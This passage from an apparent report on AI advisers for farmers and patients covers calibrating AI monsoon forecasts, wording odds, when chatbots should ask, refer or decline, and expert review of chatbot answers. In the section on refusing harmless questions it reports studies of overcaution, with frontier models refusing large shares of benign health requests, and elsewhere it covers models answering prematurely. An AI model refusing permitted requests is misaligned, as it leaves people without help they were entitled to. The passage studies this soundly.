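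Explaining the odds clearly would have done harm if the odds were wrong, and the raw AI forecasts were overconfident. Google's NeuralGCM, one of the two AI weather models in the programme, produces 30 simulations of the coming weeks. If 24 of them show the monsoon starting next week, the raw forecast is 80%. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared such figures with past monsoons and found that most models gave probabilities that were too high. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that high probabilities were also overstated in forecasts of false starts.

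Two features of the method probably contributed. Simulations from one model share its faults, so their agreement can be misleading, just as a chatbot can repeat the same mistake in ten answers. The models also could not predict rain far enough ahead to check for the dry spell that follows a false start. In their test of the raw forecasts, Aitken and colleagues counted a wet spell as the start of the monsoon unless a dry spell followed before the simulation ended, so they would have counted some false starts as real.

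Aitken and colleagues corrected the forecasts with a statistical model fitted to past monsoons. It combines the rainfall predicted by the two AI models with odds based on historical start dates, and gives the chance that the monsoon will start in each of the next four weeks or later. If raw forecasts of 80% had come true only half the time, the fitting would lower them towards 50%. The fitting also determines how much weight each source gets, which can shift from the AI forecasts for next week towards historical dates for the fourth week. The model gives less weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when early rain often stops.

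The team compared the result with what a farmer could work out from historical onset dates and the fact that the rains had not begun. In one region, knowing that the rains have not begun by 26 June raises the chance that they start in the following week from 9% to 42%. The two figures imply that the monsoon has already started by 26 June in about 79 years out of 100. It starts in the following week in 9 of the remaining 21 years, or roughly 42%.

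Suppose an AI model gave a 30% chance for that week and the rains then came. A farmer who had replaced her own 42% with the model's 30% would have been worse informed, even though the model would look impressive when judged against the 9%. One week ahead, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes was about 15% smaller for the blended forecasts than for the stricter baseline. This advantage shrank for forecasts made further ahead but lasted out to four weeks.

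In 2025, the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and news reports led many people to expect early rain everywhere. Within a week it stalled, and it did not move north again for more than two weeks. The blended forecasts had predicted this pause, but they were less useful where the rain came early. In seven areas it had started before any message went out, and in five others a message went out one to three days after the start. Each area was more than 200 kilometres across, so the odds in a message might not fit a particular village.

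Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more profitable crops because of the forecast. He told the organisers he now trusts it more, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which helped run the programme. One success is weak evidence for that trust, but the findings in Karnataka suggest that the trust will make him slower to abandon the forecasts when one is wrong.

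Better evidence could come from the state of Odisha, which randomly chose 57 of its administrative blocks to receive voice calls as well as texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025* describes a telephone survey of 2,058 farmers in those blocks and in 61 blocks that received only texts. The trial's registration, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), lists planting dates, crop damage and understanding of probability among the outcomes, but includes no results. Since both groups received the texts, the trial can measure only what the calls added.

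### Instructions or odds?

A farmer with a good forecast must still decide what to do, and plain instructions spare her that work. *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* quotes the plant scientist Arun Shanker, who wants the monsoon messages to include soil moisture, heat stress and the crop's sensitivity at each growth stage. He also warns that if a forecast wrongly predicts an early monsoon, seedlings can die and the farmer may have to sow again.

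Weather-based farming advice has had promising results. The Innovation Commission cites a pest alert for potato growers in Bangladesh that led to 7% higher yields, and advice in Odisha that raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer, or by $30 to $47 where there was too much rain. But its review does not separate the effect of the advice from that of the weather information, and the commission calls for more tests of how to combine the two.

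Farmers can also overlook a forecast when it comes with too much other advice. They changed their behaviour in five of the six randomised trials of forecasts in the review. The exception was a trial of a service in Maharashtra that sent up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops.

The main argument for giving farmers odds is that farmers differ, which is also why Aitken and colleagues prefer probabilities to a single verdict. In Telangana, the same forecast led some farmers to plant less and others to plant more, so telling everyone to plant more would have been bad advice for the first group. This supports giving farmers information as well as instructions, but it is weaker support for percentages because the forecast consisted of dates and a track record.

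A single instruction, such as "plant now" or "wait", can be wrong for some farmers or for all of them. In a hypothetical case, the first rain has fallen and there is a 70% chance that it will last. A farmer who plants all her beans now will be $40 better off than if she waits, provided the rain lasts, and $60 worse off if it stops. On average she gains $10 by planting. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, a farmer with $1,000 should plant everything. For a farmer with only $100, planting everything is as bad as a certain loss of about $4, but planting half is as good as a certain gain of about $2, so she should plant only some of her beans now.

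Telling each farmer the 70% figure would let her choose, but few people would use it to calculate how much to plant. A chatbot can do the arithmetic in advance and tell her to plant all her seed if she could easily buy more, and half if she could not. She can check which condition applies to her, and can still ask for the 70% figure if she wants to judge for herself.

*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026), a trial registered in June 2026, will test some of this with a chatbot in northern Nigeria. It covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, with 60 villages in each of four groups. All the households can use the Telegram chatbot, in the local language or English, for advice on how much fertiliser to use and when.

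In the first group, the chatbot gives single estimates of the returns from fertiliser. In the second, it also explains that harvests and prices vary, shows returns under several scenarios, and adjusts its guidance for risk. The third group gets this chatbot and a short video about risk. The fourth gets the chatbot and plays an investment game for real rewards, in which farmers choose how much to spend on fertiliser, see the results, and are encouraged to ask the chatbot about the chances of different returns.

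The researchers will measure fertiliser use, yields, earnings, trust and farmers' sense of control over their decisions. The trial has no results yet, and the registry lists it as running until the end of 2027.

Comparing the third and fourth groups should show whether playing a game teaches more than watching a video, because the researchers tried to give both groups about the same exposure to the subject. Differences between the first two groups will be harder to interpret, because the second chatbot differs from the first in several ways. Earnings from one harvest also can't show which chatbot gave better advice, because caution lowers earnings in a good season.

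### Counts, scenarios, games and voice

A count such as "seven years in ten" is easy to say on the telephone, and the listener can follow it on her fingers. Burlig and colleagues measured beliefs by asking farmers in Telangana to lay out their expectations with ten beans. The farmers were able to do this, which is a good sign that they would understand a forecast shown the same way. An extension officer could explain a forecast with beans, and a chatbot could send a picture of them.

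An adviser that gives farmers odds as a count, such as "seven in ten", should say what it is counting. For a monsoon forecast, that is past years. For a crop disease, the operator could report that 35 of 50 similar photographs checked by its agronomists showed the fungus. If the operator has no such record and rewrites the model's 70% confidence as "seven in ten", it wrongly implies that the figure comes from past cases.

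Scenarios express risk in money. Suppose a $30 bag of fertiliser brings back $70 in good rains, $40 in ordinary rains and $10 in poor ones. A farmer can see that she might lose $20 and consider whether she could afford to, but she can't see how likely that loss is. If poor rains come in two years out of ten but she assumes the three scenarios are equally likely, she will overestimate her risk. Advisers should therefore state how many years out of ten each scenario happens.

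Games let a farmer play through many seasons in an afternoon and see that a good decision can turn out badly. But they take more of her time than a message does, and she may not learn this from playing. The coffee growers in Surendra and colleagues' games lost faith in forecasts after a miss, just as users of the real service did.

Voice calls reach people who can't read, but listeners can't look back at a number they've forgotten. A call should therefore give the instruction first, then one set of odds, and let the listener replay the message. Of 339 farmers in PxD's 2024 survey, 49% wanted forecasts by text, 29% by telephone and 16% on WhatsApp. PxD had sent these farmers text messages, so people who can't read may have been less likely to respond. The Innovation Commission reports that Odisha's voice service cost less than 20 cents per farmer a year once it reached five million users,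 so cost need not rule out calls.

A service can also combine formats. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes monsoon advice sent on WhatsApp as local-language text, voice notes and images. Farmers with different levels of literacy can choose between these formats, although offering a format doesn't prove that people understand it.

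### When software translates the hedge

Many AI advisers write their answers in English and then translate them, which can make a hedge stronger or weaker. Hindi weather reports often use *sambhavna* for a chance of rain, and it can mean either a possibility or a probability. If a translation program uses it for both "rain is possible" and "rain is probable", a farmer in Bihar can't tell a small chance from a good one. Even in English, replacing "I'm pretty sure" with "I'm quite sure" greatly changed how often people relied on an answer. A translation program is unlikely to preserve such a fine distinction, and the model's confidence score will not show that it was lost.

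Numbers are easier to translate accurately than adverbs such as "probably", so the odds should always include a count. An operator can also write a short list of phrases, each for a range of probabilities, and pay native speakers to translate them once. The software would then insert the matching translation instead of translating a new hedge every time.

Interviewers could test those phrases cheaply with ten beans. They could play each phrase to farmers in every language and ask them to lay out beans to show how likely they think the event is. If Swahili speakers lay out eight beans for a phrase that stands for six chances in ten, the operator should choose another phrase.

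An adviser needs to explain the event as carefully as the odds. "Onset" is a scientist's word, and some farmers do not count early rain as the monsoon. Farmers in Telangana plan by kartes, so a forecast for "the second half of Aarudra" may mean more to them than one for the first week of July.

### One recommendation, worded badly and well

Suppose the bean farmer in Embu asks whether to plant now that it has finally rained. She could not easily buy seed again, but the chatbot does not know this. The chance that the rain will last is again 70%, based on past seasons that began the same way.

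An example of a bad answer to a farmer is "There is a 70% probability of favourable onset conditions, so planting may be advisable. Weather is unpredictable. Please consult your local extension officer." She may not know what the 70% refers to, and "may be advisable" leaves her unsure whether the chatbot is recommending planting. The chatbot also doesn't tell her that she could lose her seed.

A better message would be: "Plant half your beans now. Keep the other half until the rain has lasted another week. In ten seasons that start like this one, the rain lasts in about seven. In about three, it stops and the young plants die. If you can easily buy more seed, plant all your beans now."

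The cautious instruction comes first, in case the line drops or she stops listening. The rest helps her decide whether the instruction fits her case, in words that software can translate with little risk of error. The chatbot doesn't send her to the extension officer, because he can't predict how long the rain will last any better than it can.

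## When should an adviser ask, refer or decline?

Nobody could have told the bean farmer in Embu how long the rain would last, so the best reply was a recommendation that included the odds. For some other questions, the adviser should abstain, meaning that it withholds its recommendation. What the user should do next depends on why the adviser abstained.

Suppose a chatbot replies "I don't know" to three farmers. The first asked what to spray on yellow spots but didn't name her crop, so the chatbot should have asked which crop she was growing. The second described a disease that the chatbot's documents don't cover, so it should have referred him to someone who can examine the plants. The third asked how to mix a weedkiller that his government has banned, and the chatbot should have declined to give instructions, as an extension officer should. After "I don't know", the first farmer is left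 without an answer she could have had by typing one word, and the third may look for the instructions elsewhere.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question takes little of the user's time, but it helps only if an answer could change what the user should do. The farmer with spotted leaves, for example, gains $100 by spraying if the leaves have the fungus and loses $60 if they don't. At a 50% chance of fungus, spraying brings her $20 on average. Suppose the chatbot asks her to look for white fuzz under the spots, which she has a 50% chance of finding. If fuzz raises the chance of fungus to 80% and its absence lowers it to 20%, she should spray only if she finds it. That brings her $34 on average, so the question is worth $14. If the answers could only move the chance to 55% or 45%, a farmer who is indifferent to risk should spray in both cases, so the question is worth nothing.

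*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui et al., 2025) applied a similar rule to real conversations from Ask Extension, a service where American experts answer the public's questions about plants. Under this rule, a model should ask for a missing fact only if the user cannot reach her goal without it. The best models tested chose correctly between asking and answering 63% of the time. Those models, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, and current ones probably do better.

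Newer models still answer too soon, mostly when a question looks harmless. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. When a question lacked context that physicians thought necessary but contained no obvious sign of danger, 73% to 96% of replies, depending on the model, gave guidance that the facts did not support. The range was 5% to 36% for incomplete questions that suggested an emergency. The question from the dizzy woman with the new blood pressure tablet would probably fall into the first group, because she has not mentioned that she fainted this morning.

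Handler and colleagues also tried a general instruction to ask, abstain or send the user for urgent care when the facts called for it. It lowered the overall rate of premature answers by 4 to 8 percentage points. On questions with enough context, the models asked or escalated in about 3.5% of cases with or without the instruction, so it did not add needless caution. Other language models graded the replies, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between the harmless-looking and urgent questions.

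One question is often not enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, measured how incomplete a problem is by the smallest number of missing facts guaranteed to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough if it is a shark, but in the worst case the questioner must also ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so the number is three.

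In logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true number barely improved their choice of what to ask, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information to solve the problem. A poor first question did little lasting damage if the model kept asking. But in problems built from clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which finding is relevant next, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually learned everything it needed.

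These results favour a short fixed list of opening questions for common complaints. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots that can also book appointments, sets a similar standard. To earn a good mark, a chatbot must ask at least two or three targeted questions before it recommends a level of care, and must not ask for anything already in the patient's record. Questions asked after it books the appointment do not count. In an emergency, the chatbot may skip most of the questions.

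### KrishokTech puts the rules outside the model

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers in which the language model only drafts answers. Separate software, made up mostly of fixed rules, decides whether a request may go ahead and which doses the farmer sees. The system covers six crops, including rice and potatoes, and searches about 2,100 passages of official Bangladeshi guidance.

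The software first checks for dangerous requests. It converts regional spellings and Bengali typed in Latin letters into standard terms, then compares them with lists of high-risk chemicals and of words that suggest poisoning or a personal crisis. A farmer who asks how to apply paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, gets a safety notice and a button that calls the Krishi Call Centre, a farming helpline. The software directs anyone whose message is about poisoning or self-harm to the national emergency number. In both cases it stops there, without searching for documents or drafting an answer. This check stopped nine of 200 real questions from farmers. Eight were about matters the system does not cover, such as livestock or training courses, and one was a false alarm.

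Next, the software checks whether the question names a crop. If a farmer writes that her leaves have yellow spots and asks which pesticide to use, the software does not search, because it could retrieve guidance for the wrong crop. Instead, it shows her a list of crops to choose from, some chemical-free guidance and an option to call the helpline. Of the 200 questions, 30 asked for a treatment without naming a crop. The software stopped all 30 and let the other 170 through. A language model doing the same job stopped only about 20 questions, so it must have missed about a third or more of the 30.

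That perfect score is for detecting whether a question names a crop, which is easier than detecting whether it contains enough information. The software also recorded the wrong crop for about nine of the 200 questions. A farmer can name her crop and still leave out the age of the plants or the recent weather, and the check covers only a few such details.

If the farmer sends a photograph, another program on her device identifies the crop. The system accepts the result if the program gives it a probability of at least 90%. If the probability is between 40% and 90%, the system shows her the two most likely crops and asks which is right. Below 40%, it asks for a new photograph. Reza and colleagues did not calibrate these probabilities for crops outside their data, so the program may give a high probability to a wrong result for one of those crops.

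Sometimes a farmer's photograph and text disagree. In Reza and colleagues' example, a farmer attaches a picture of a rice leaf but asks about potato blight. The system withholds all advice about chemicals until she confirms which crop she means. It caught 453 of 454 such conflicts, missing one that referred to the crop only indirectly, and raised no false alarms on 454 matching pairs. The researchers constructed 400 of the conflicts themselves, and only 54 came from farmers' questions.

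After the language model writes a draft, the software compares every dose with the retrieved passage and the official range, and deletes any sentence whose dose it cannot support. The researchers inserted 118 wrong doses into 38 answers they had already verified. The software removed 114 of them and left all 38 original answers unchanged. In a larger, harder test, it caught 296 of 350 inserted errors. It found every dose that was too high or too low, but only 73% of wrong units and 65% of invented waiting times between spraying and harvest.

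If the software deletes a bad dose but leaves the recommendation to use a fungicide, the farmer may guess how much to use. KrishokTech's screen has a panel that shows what the software removed, but a farmer who hears the answer read aloud or gets it by text message may never see it. The reply itself should say that the dose is missing and that she should not spray until she has found it on the label or asked the helpline.

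All of these tests measure whether the software follows its own rules. Reza and colleagues have not measured what farmers decided, how their crops did or how many extra calls the helpline received. The software also doesn't check whether the diagnosis is right, so a farmer could receive a verified dose of a product that does nothing for her plants.

### Three models, three policies

Rules are easier to write for six crops than for the whole of medicine, where far more facts might be missing. A medical operator may therefore prefer to let the model choose. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how three models choose between naming a diagnosis, asking for more information and referring the patient to a clinician. The researchers showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the information about 50 artificial patients from a diagnostic dataset, which made 200 situations. They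 did not tell the models how much information was hidden.

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. An operator that switched from GPT to Gemini would go from referring one case in four to almost none, even if its patients stayed the same. Yang and Wu cannot tell which model chose best, because the dataset records the right diagnosis but not the right action. They also turned off GPT's step-by-step reasoning and left the other two models at their default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

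The researchers then examined what Qwen gained by asking. When it asked, it chose one question from a list of the hidden facts, saw the answer, and had to diagnose or refer. For comparison, the researchers revealed a hidden fact at random, which gave 105 pairs. Qwen made 71 diagnoses after its own questions, 46 of them correct, and 60 after random facts, 40 of them correct. Its own questions therefore led to six more correct diagnoses and five more wrong ones. These increases could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that a model becomes more accurate when it becomes more willing to diagnose.

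Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or to abstain.

| Outcome in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or refer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra choices, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 right ones. It also made some new diagnoses, both right and wrong, so overall it had 27 fewer right diagnoses and two fewer wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does more than 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. Coverage, the share of cases that the adviser answers itself, fell from 68.5% to 54%.

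The experiment probably makes asking look worse than it is. In 25 of the 92 situations without a diagnosis, Qwen had already seen the whole record and still asked for more. The test stopped there, but a real patient could have replied that she had nothing to add, and the model could then have diagnosed or referred her. The model could also ask only one question, while many patients would need to answer several.

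### How the wording of the option changes its use

The label on an abstention option affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions with the right answer removed, leaving three wrong answers and an option that let the model avoid them. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it was labelled "None of the Above", compared with 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". Choosing at random would have given 25%.

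Part of this drop may be reasonable. If a model has ruled out all three answers, "None of the Above" describes its position better than "I don't know". But the other choices were all wrong, and a doctor would have avoided them under any of the three labels.

Guo and colleagues then offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", and told the models to choose the second if they were unsure. On average, the models chose it for only 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the collection, and chose a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time. Adding the option also changed how often the models picked wrong answers, in a direction that is hard to predict. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers became 3 percentage points more common on the journal cases and 2 points less common on exam questions.

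Machcha and colleagues report more encouragingly that an explicit option to abstain consistently led to safer abstention. This and Guo and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Machcha and colleagues compared having an option with having none, while Guo and colleagues compared different labels or added a second option to the first. But models do not always use the option. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) labelled it "I abstain" and presented it as a decision on which a patient's safety depended. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

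A chatbot in conversation writes freely instead of picking from a list, so these percentages will not carry over directly. The pattern still matters for referral because "ask an extension officer" resembles "I need assistance", the label that models used least. An operator that lets the model decide should test several wordings on its own users' questions before choosing one.

### Refusing harmless questions

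An operator can also make a chatbot too cautious. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests as requests that sound risky but should be safe to answer. They kept the 31,920 rewrites that a majority of seven content-screening programs classified as harmless, and tested 30 models on them. On the roughly 1,000 hardest requests, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

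Patients will meet refusals far less often than this, because Zhang and colleagues put a request in the hard group only if at least ten of the 30 models had refused it. Some of the refusals also look right. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep the intention of the original request, and one rewritten request was for a way to recolour skin images to support an illusory story about pigmented skin. The comparison between models is more useful, because all 30 received the same requests. The near-zero rate for Qwen-Max shows that the high refusal rates result from how developers train their models, and that developers could lower them.

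However, Qwen-Max was also less likely than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models to refuse requests that really were harmful. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be of little use. Zhang and colleagues counted how many replies safely answered at least part of the question, which they call safe completion. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the hard requests, but it did this for about 70% of them.

### When the chatbot is the only adviser

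Answering is more dangerous when the user has no way to check the answer. A patient with a doctor may learn that a dose is wrong before she takes it, but a farmer with nobody else to ask will measure out whatever dose of pesticide the chatbot gives her. If it is ten times too strong, she and her children will breathe it in. If the chatbot declines to answer, she might make the long trip to an extension officer, which she would have skipped after a fluent answer.

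The argument for answering starts with what the user will do if the adviser doesn't answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources, although the researchers did not study whether this happens. The worry is plausible for the Kenyan farmers who knew of no good alternative to Farmer.Chat. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it would have been in many of the NOHARM cases.

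An adviser that is too unsure to recommend a treatment can often still advise against one. Suppose the chatbot estimates only a 30% chance that the spotted leaves have the fungus. It can tell the farmer not to buy a spray yet, which costs her nothing. If it recommended the spray, she would lose $12 on average. If it declined to answer, she would ask a shopkeeper whose products are right one time in five and lose $28 on average, so refusing would be worse for her than giving bad advice.

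The chatbot should therefore decline to give an instruction only if following it would probably leave the user worse off than what they would do without it. Low confidence alone is seldom a reason to decline, because the chatbot can nearly always say something true and safe. It should decline to tell a farmer how to mix a banned weedkiller, but he still needs a way to control his weeds. The chatbot can suggest weeding by hand and give him the number of a helpline that can tell him which products are legal.

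The user may already have bought the weedkiller and be determined to use it. Telling him to wear gloves and never to keep it in a drinks bottle could prevent a death, but he might take the advice as permission. If he already has the weedkiller, the warning probably does more good than harm, provided the chatbot also tells him plainly not to use it.

### What a useful non-answer contains

A chatbot that withholds its recommendation should still tell the user what it knows, what information is missing, what she can safely do in the meantime, whom to contact and how soon. In an example from Handler and colleagues, a patient wrote about recurrent hand tremors without giving any context. Grok 3's first reply gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. When the researchers added their safety instruction, Grok 3 mentioned the causes briefly,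 put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when the patient would need emergency care. The first reply met 8% of the physicians' criteria and the second met 75%. This is only one example, chosen by the researchers, but it suggests that a shorter reply can be more complete.

Users are more likely to act in time if they know why the matter is urgent. *PatientAgentBench* gives credit for connecting the urgency to the patient's condition, such as by explaining that her diabetes makes an infection more serious. Similarly, a farmer has more reason to call today if she knows how fast the disease spreads.

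Suppose a potato grower in Bangladesh sends a blurred photograph of dark spots and asks what to spray. The chatbot cannot tell late blight, which spreads fast in cool, wet weather, from early blight, which is slower. It could reply:

"Don't buy a spray yet. This could be late blight or early blight, and they may need different sprays. I can't tell which from this photo. Early tomorrow, turn over a few spotted leaves and look for white fuzz around the spots. Until then, keep water off the leaves and stay out of the field while the plants are wet. If you find fuzz, or the spots are spreading quickly, call the Krishi Call Centre on 16123 tomorrow morning, because late blight can ruin a field within days. Otherwise, send me a clear photo of both sides of a leaf."

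The reply combines a clarifying question with a referral, and what the farmer sees decides which applies. She needs the part about spreading spots because late blight may not show fuzz in dry weather. An operator should check that someone answers the phone number before including it.

The woman with the new blood pressure tablet wants to know at nine in the evening whether to skip tonight's dose. The chatbot does not know which tablet she takes or what her blood pressure is. It could reply:

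"If you have fainted, or have chest pain, trouble breathing, a swollen face or weakness on one side, call an ambulance now. Otherwise, sit or lie down, get up slowly and don't drive. New blood pressure tablets often cause dizziness. Whether to take tonight's dose depends on which tablet it is and how low your blood pressure is, and I don't know either of those. Before you take it, ring a late-opening pharmacy or a nurse helpline and tell them the name of the tablet and your blood pressure reading, if you have one. If you can't get through, send me the same details."

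The message lists the danger signs first because they would change the rest of the advice, and because the patient did not think to mention that she had fainted. Once she has read them, she should call an ambulance and can ignore the rest of the message. For a patient who has not fainted, the message explains the delay and tells her to call by the time of her next dose. The last sentence is for a patient who finds the pharmacy closed and the helpline busy.

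## How can local experts be brought in when there are too few of them?

A helpline is no use to a potato grower who finds white fuzz under her plants' leaves if nobody answers it. How many experts a service needs and how long users wait depend mainly on which answers the experts see.

An expert can approve every answer before the user gets it, as extension officers in Ghana do in a pest-advice service described in *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). An expert can also take only the questions that the chatbot cannot answer. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in Rajasthan, where nurse-midwives helped a chatbot for village health workers. Or an expert can correct answers that the user has already seen, as doctors at an eye hospital in Bangalore did with CataractBot (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024, *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*).

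| Service | What the user sees while waiting | Average wait for the expert | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezego-HITL | No new recommendation, but a button for calling the officer | Not measured | Changed the substance of 19 of 135 drafts (14%) |
| ASHABot | "I don't know", with a transcript of any spoken question | 31 hours for one nurse's reply, 59 hours for an agreed answer | Agreed on answers to 19 of 264 questions (7%) |
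| CataractBot | An answer marked with a question mark | 2 hours 40 minutes | Marked 18% of 1,797 answers as wrong or incomplete |

### Approval first: Pezego-HITL

A farmer photographs a pest in the Pezego app and assigns her report to an extension officer. One example report describes fall armyworm on maize near Ejura, with three larvae per plant and rain due within a day. The software looks up suitable pesticides in a regional database, and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, drafts the advice. A further step checks that each product is registered and that the dose suits the crop's growth stage. The officer then accepts or edits the draft, and the farmer gets a notification.

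The 135 drafts came from training workshops, and officers corrected 19 of them. Of those 19, 16 needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide, where a mistake can do the most harm. These changes included the name of a local product or the number of millilitres per knapsack sprayer. Nine needed stronger safety advice.

Outside a workshop, the 30 officers in the pilot support an average of 1,481 farmers each. To spare them, the service stores approved answers and reuses them when a new report is similar enough. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The software then computes

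s = 0.6 × (match in location) + 0.4 × (similarity of the descriptions)

and reuses the stored answer if s is at least 0.83. If the location matches perfectly, a similarity of 0.58 between the descriptions is enough.

In a simulation of 1,240 reports, the service reused a stored answer for 60%. The slowest 5% of reports took 12.9 seconds or more, compared with 28.6 seconds for a similar system without stored answers. These times cover only the computing. A farmer whose report goes to an officer also waits for him to read it, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

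Another language model rated 94% of the simulated replies as following every pesticide rule, up from 62% for GPT-5.4 nano alone. The other 6%, about 74 replies, broke at least one rule. The rating model also failed to flag three of the 19 drafts that officers had corrected. An officer might catch such an error in a new draft, but a stored answer goes out without another review.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

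Of 36 farmers surveyed in Ghana, 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. That added trust is justified only if officers are good at spotting mistakes, and evidence from American doctors is discouraging. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and most of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

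Drafts do not always save time, either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians in New York used only 19.4% of their drafts. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

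Reviewers may do better when they see more than a finished reply. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients but gives them no diagnosis or treatment advice. It writes a case note and a draft message, which a physician reads alongside the full conversation. The physician can edit and sign the message or ask to see the patient. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, final decisions were better when the system did the interviews than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians did them under the same restrictions. Those clinicians were not used to working that way, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The study also could not show whether patients would get worse while waiting, because the actors were not ill.

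### Referring only what the chatbot cannot answer

ASHABot searches government health manuals and forwards a question only if it finds no answer there. Over 107 days, 20 health workers sent it 1,612 clinical questions, and it forwarded 264 of them to 15 nurse-midwives. At least three of the nurse-midwives had to agree before the health worker got a reply.

The nurses accepted only 1,491 of the 6,915 requests the software sent them to take a question. They were not paid, and some thought the questions too basic. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer because they feared being judged for not knowing. Some questions lacked details the nurses needed to answer safely, and the nurses could not write back to ask. For example, a health worker asked about a dose without specifying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. By the time an agreed answer arrived, the health worker had usually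 found one elsewhere.

Requiring three replies helps if nurses make independent mistakes. If each nurse is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is then right 78% of the time. But nurses with the same outdated training will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them adds little accuracy and delays the answer. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that ASHABot has since grown to 869 health workers and that nurses' answers take "hours". The service may have become faster, but the 59-hour average comes from message records.

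### Answering now and correcting later

CataractBot replies to patients and their relatives in about nine seconds, with a question mark beside the answer. A doctor, or a hospital coordinator for practical questions, then marks the answer as right or wrong, and the question mark changes to a green tick or a red cross. If the answer is wrong, the user also gets a message to wait for a correction. If nobody has checked the answer within three hours, the software also sends it to a second expert.

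In *CataractBot* (2024), hospital staff worried that if patients had to wait for every answer, they would telephone repeatedly or search online. But a patient who gets an answer immediately may act on it before an expert marks it wrong. One user pointed out that some eye drops are due every two hours, so a check that takes longer comes too late.

Digital Green trained its model on experts' corrections, whereas CataractBot adds them to the documents it searches, once a senior surgeon has approved them. The share of answers that experts accepted rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise may reflect easier questions or more lenient experts. Reusing corrections can also spread mistakes. In the earlier trial, the surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave it to three people before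 anyone fixed it.

### How many officers does a service need?

Suppose a farming service's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day and each officer can answer 40. If the chatbot refers 10% of the questions to officers, the service needs 25 officers (1,000/40). At 30%, it needs 75. If officers had to approve every answer, it would need 250 officers, or 101 if it could reuse stored answers as often as Pezego did in the simulation.

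Quick checks need fewer people. A CataractBot doctor estimated that checking each answer took 15 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, seven people could check all 10,000 answers in one eight-hour day. An officer who has to ask about the field or visit it cannot work that fast.

Now suppose the operator makes its chatbot more cautious, raising referrals from 10% to 30%, but still has 25 officers. They can still answer only 1,000 cases a day, so the extra caution gets nobody an expert's answer sooner, and the queue grows by 2,000 a day. After five days, 10,000 farmers are waiting, and a new case will take ten days to reach an officer.

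### Learning to defer

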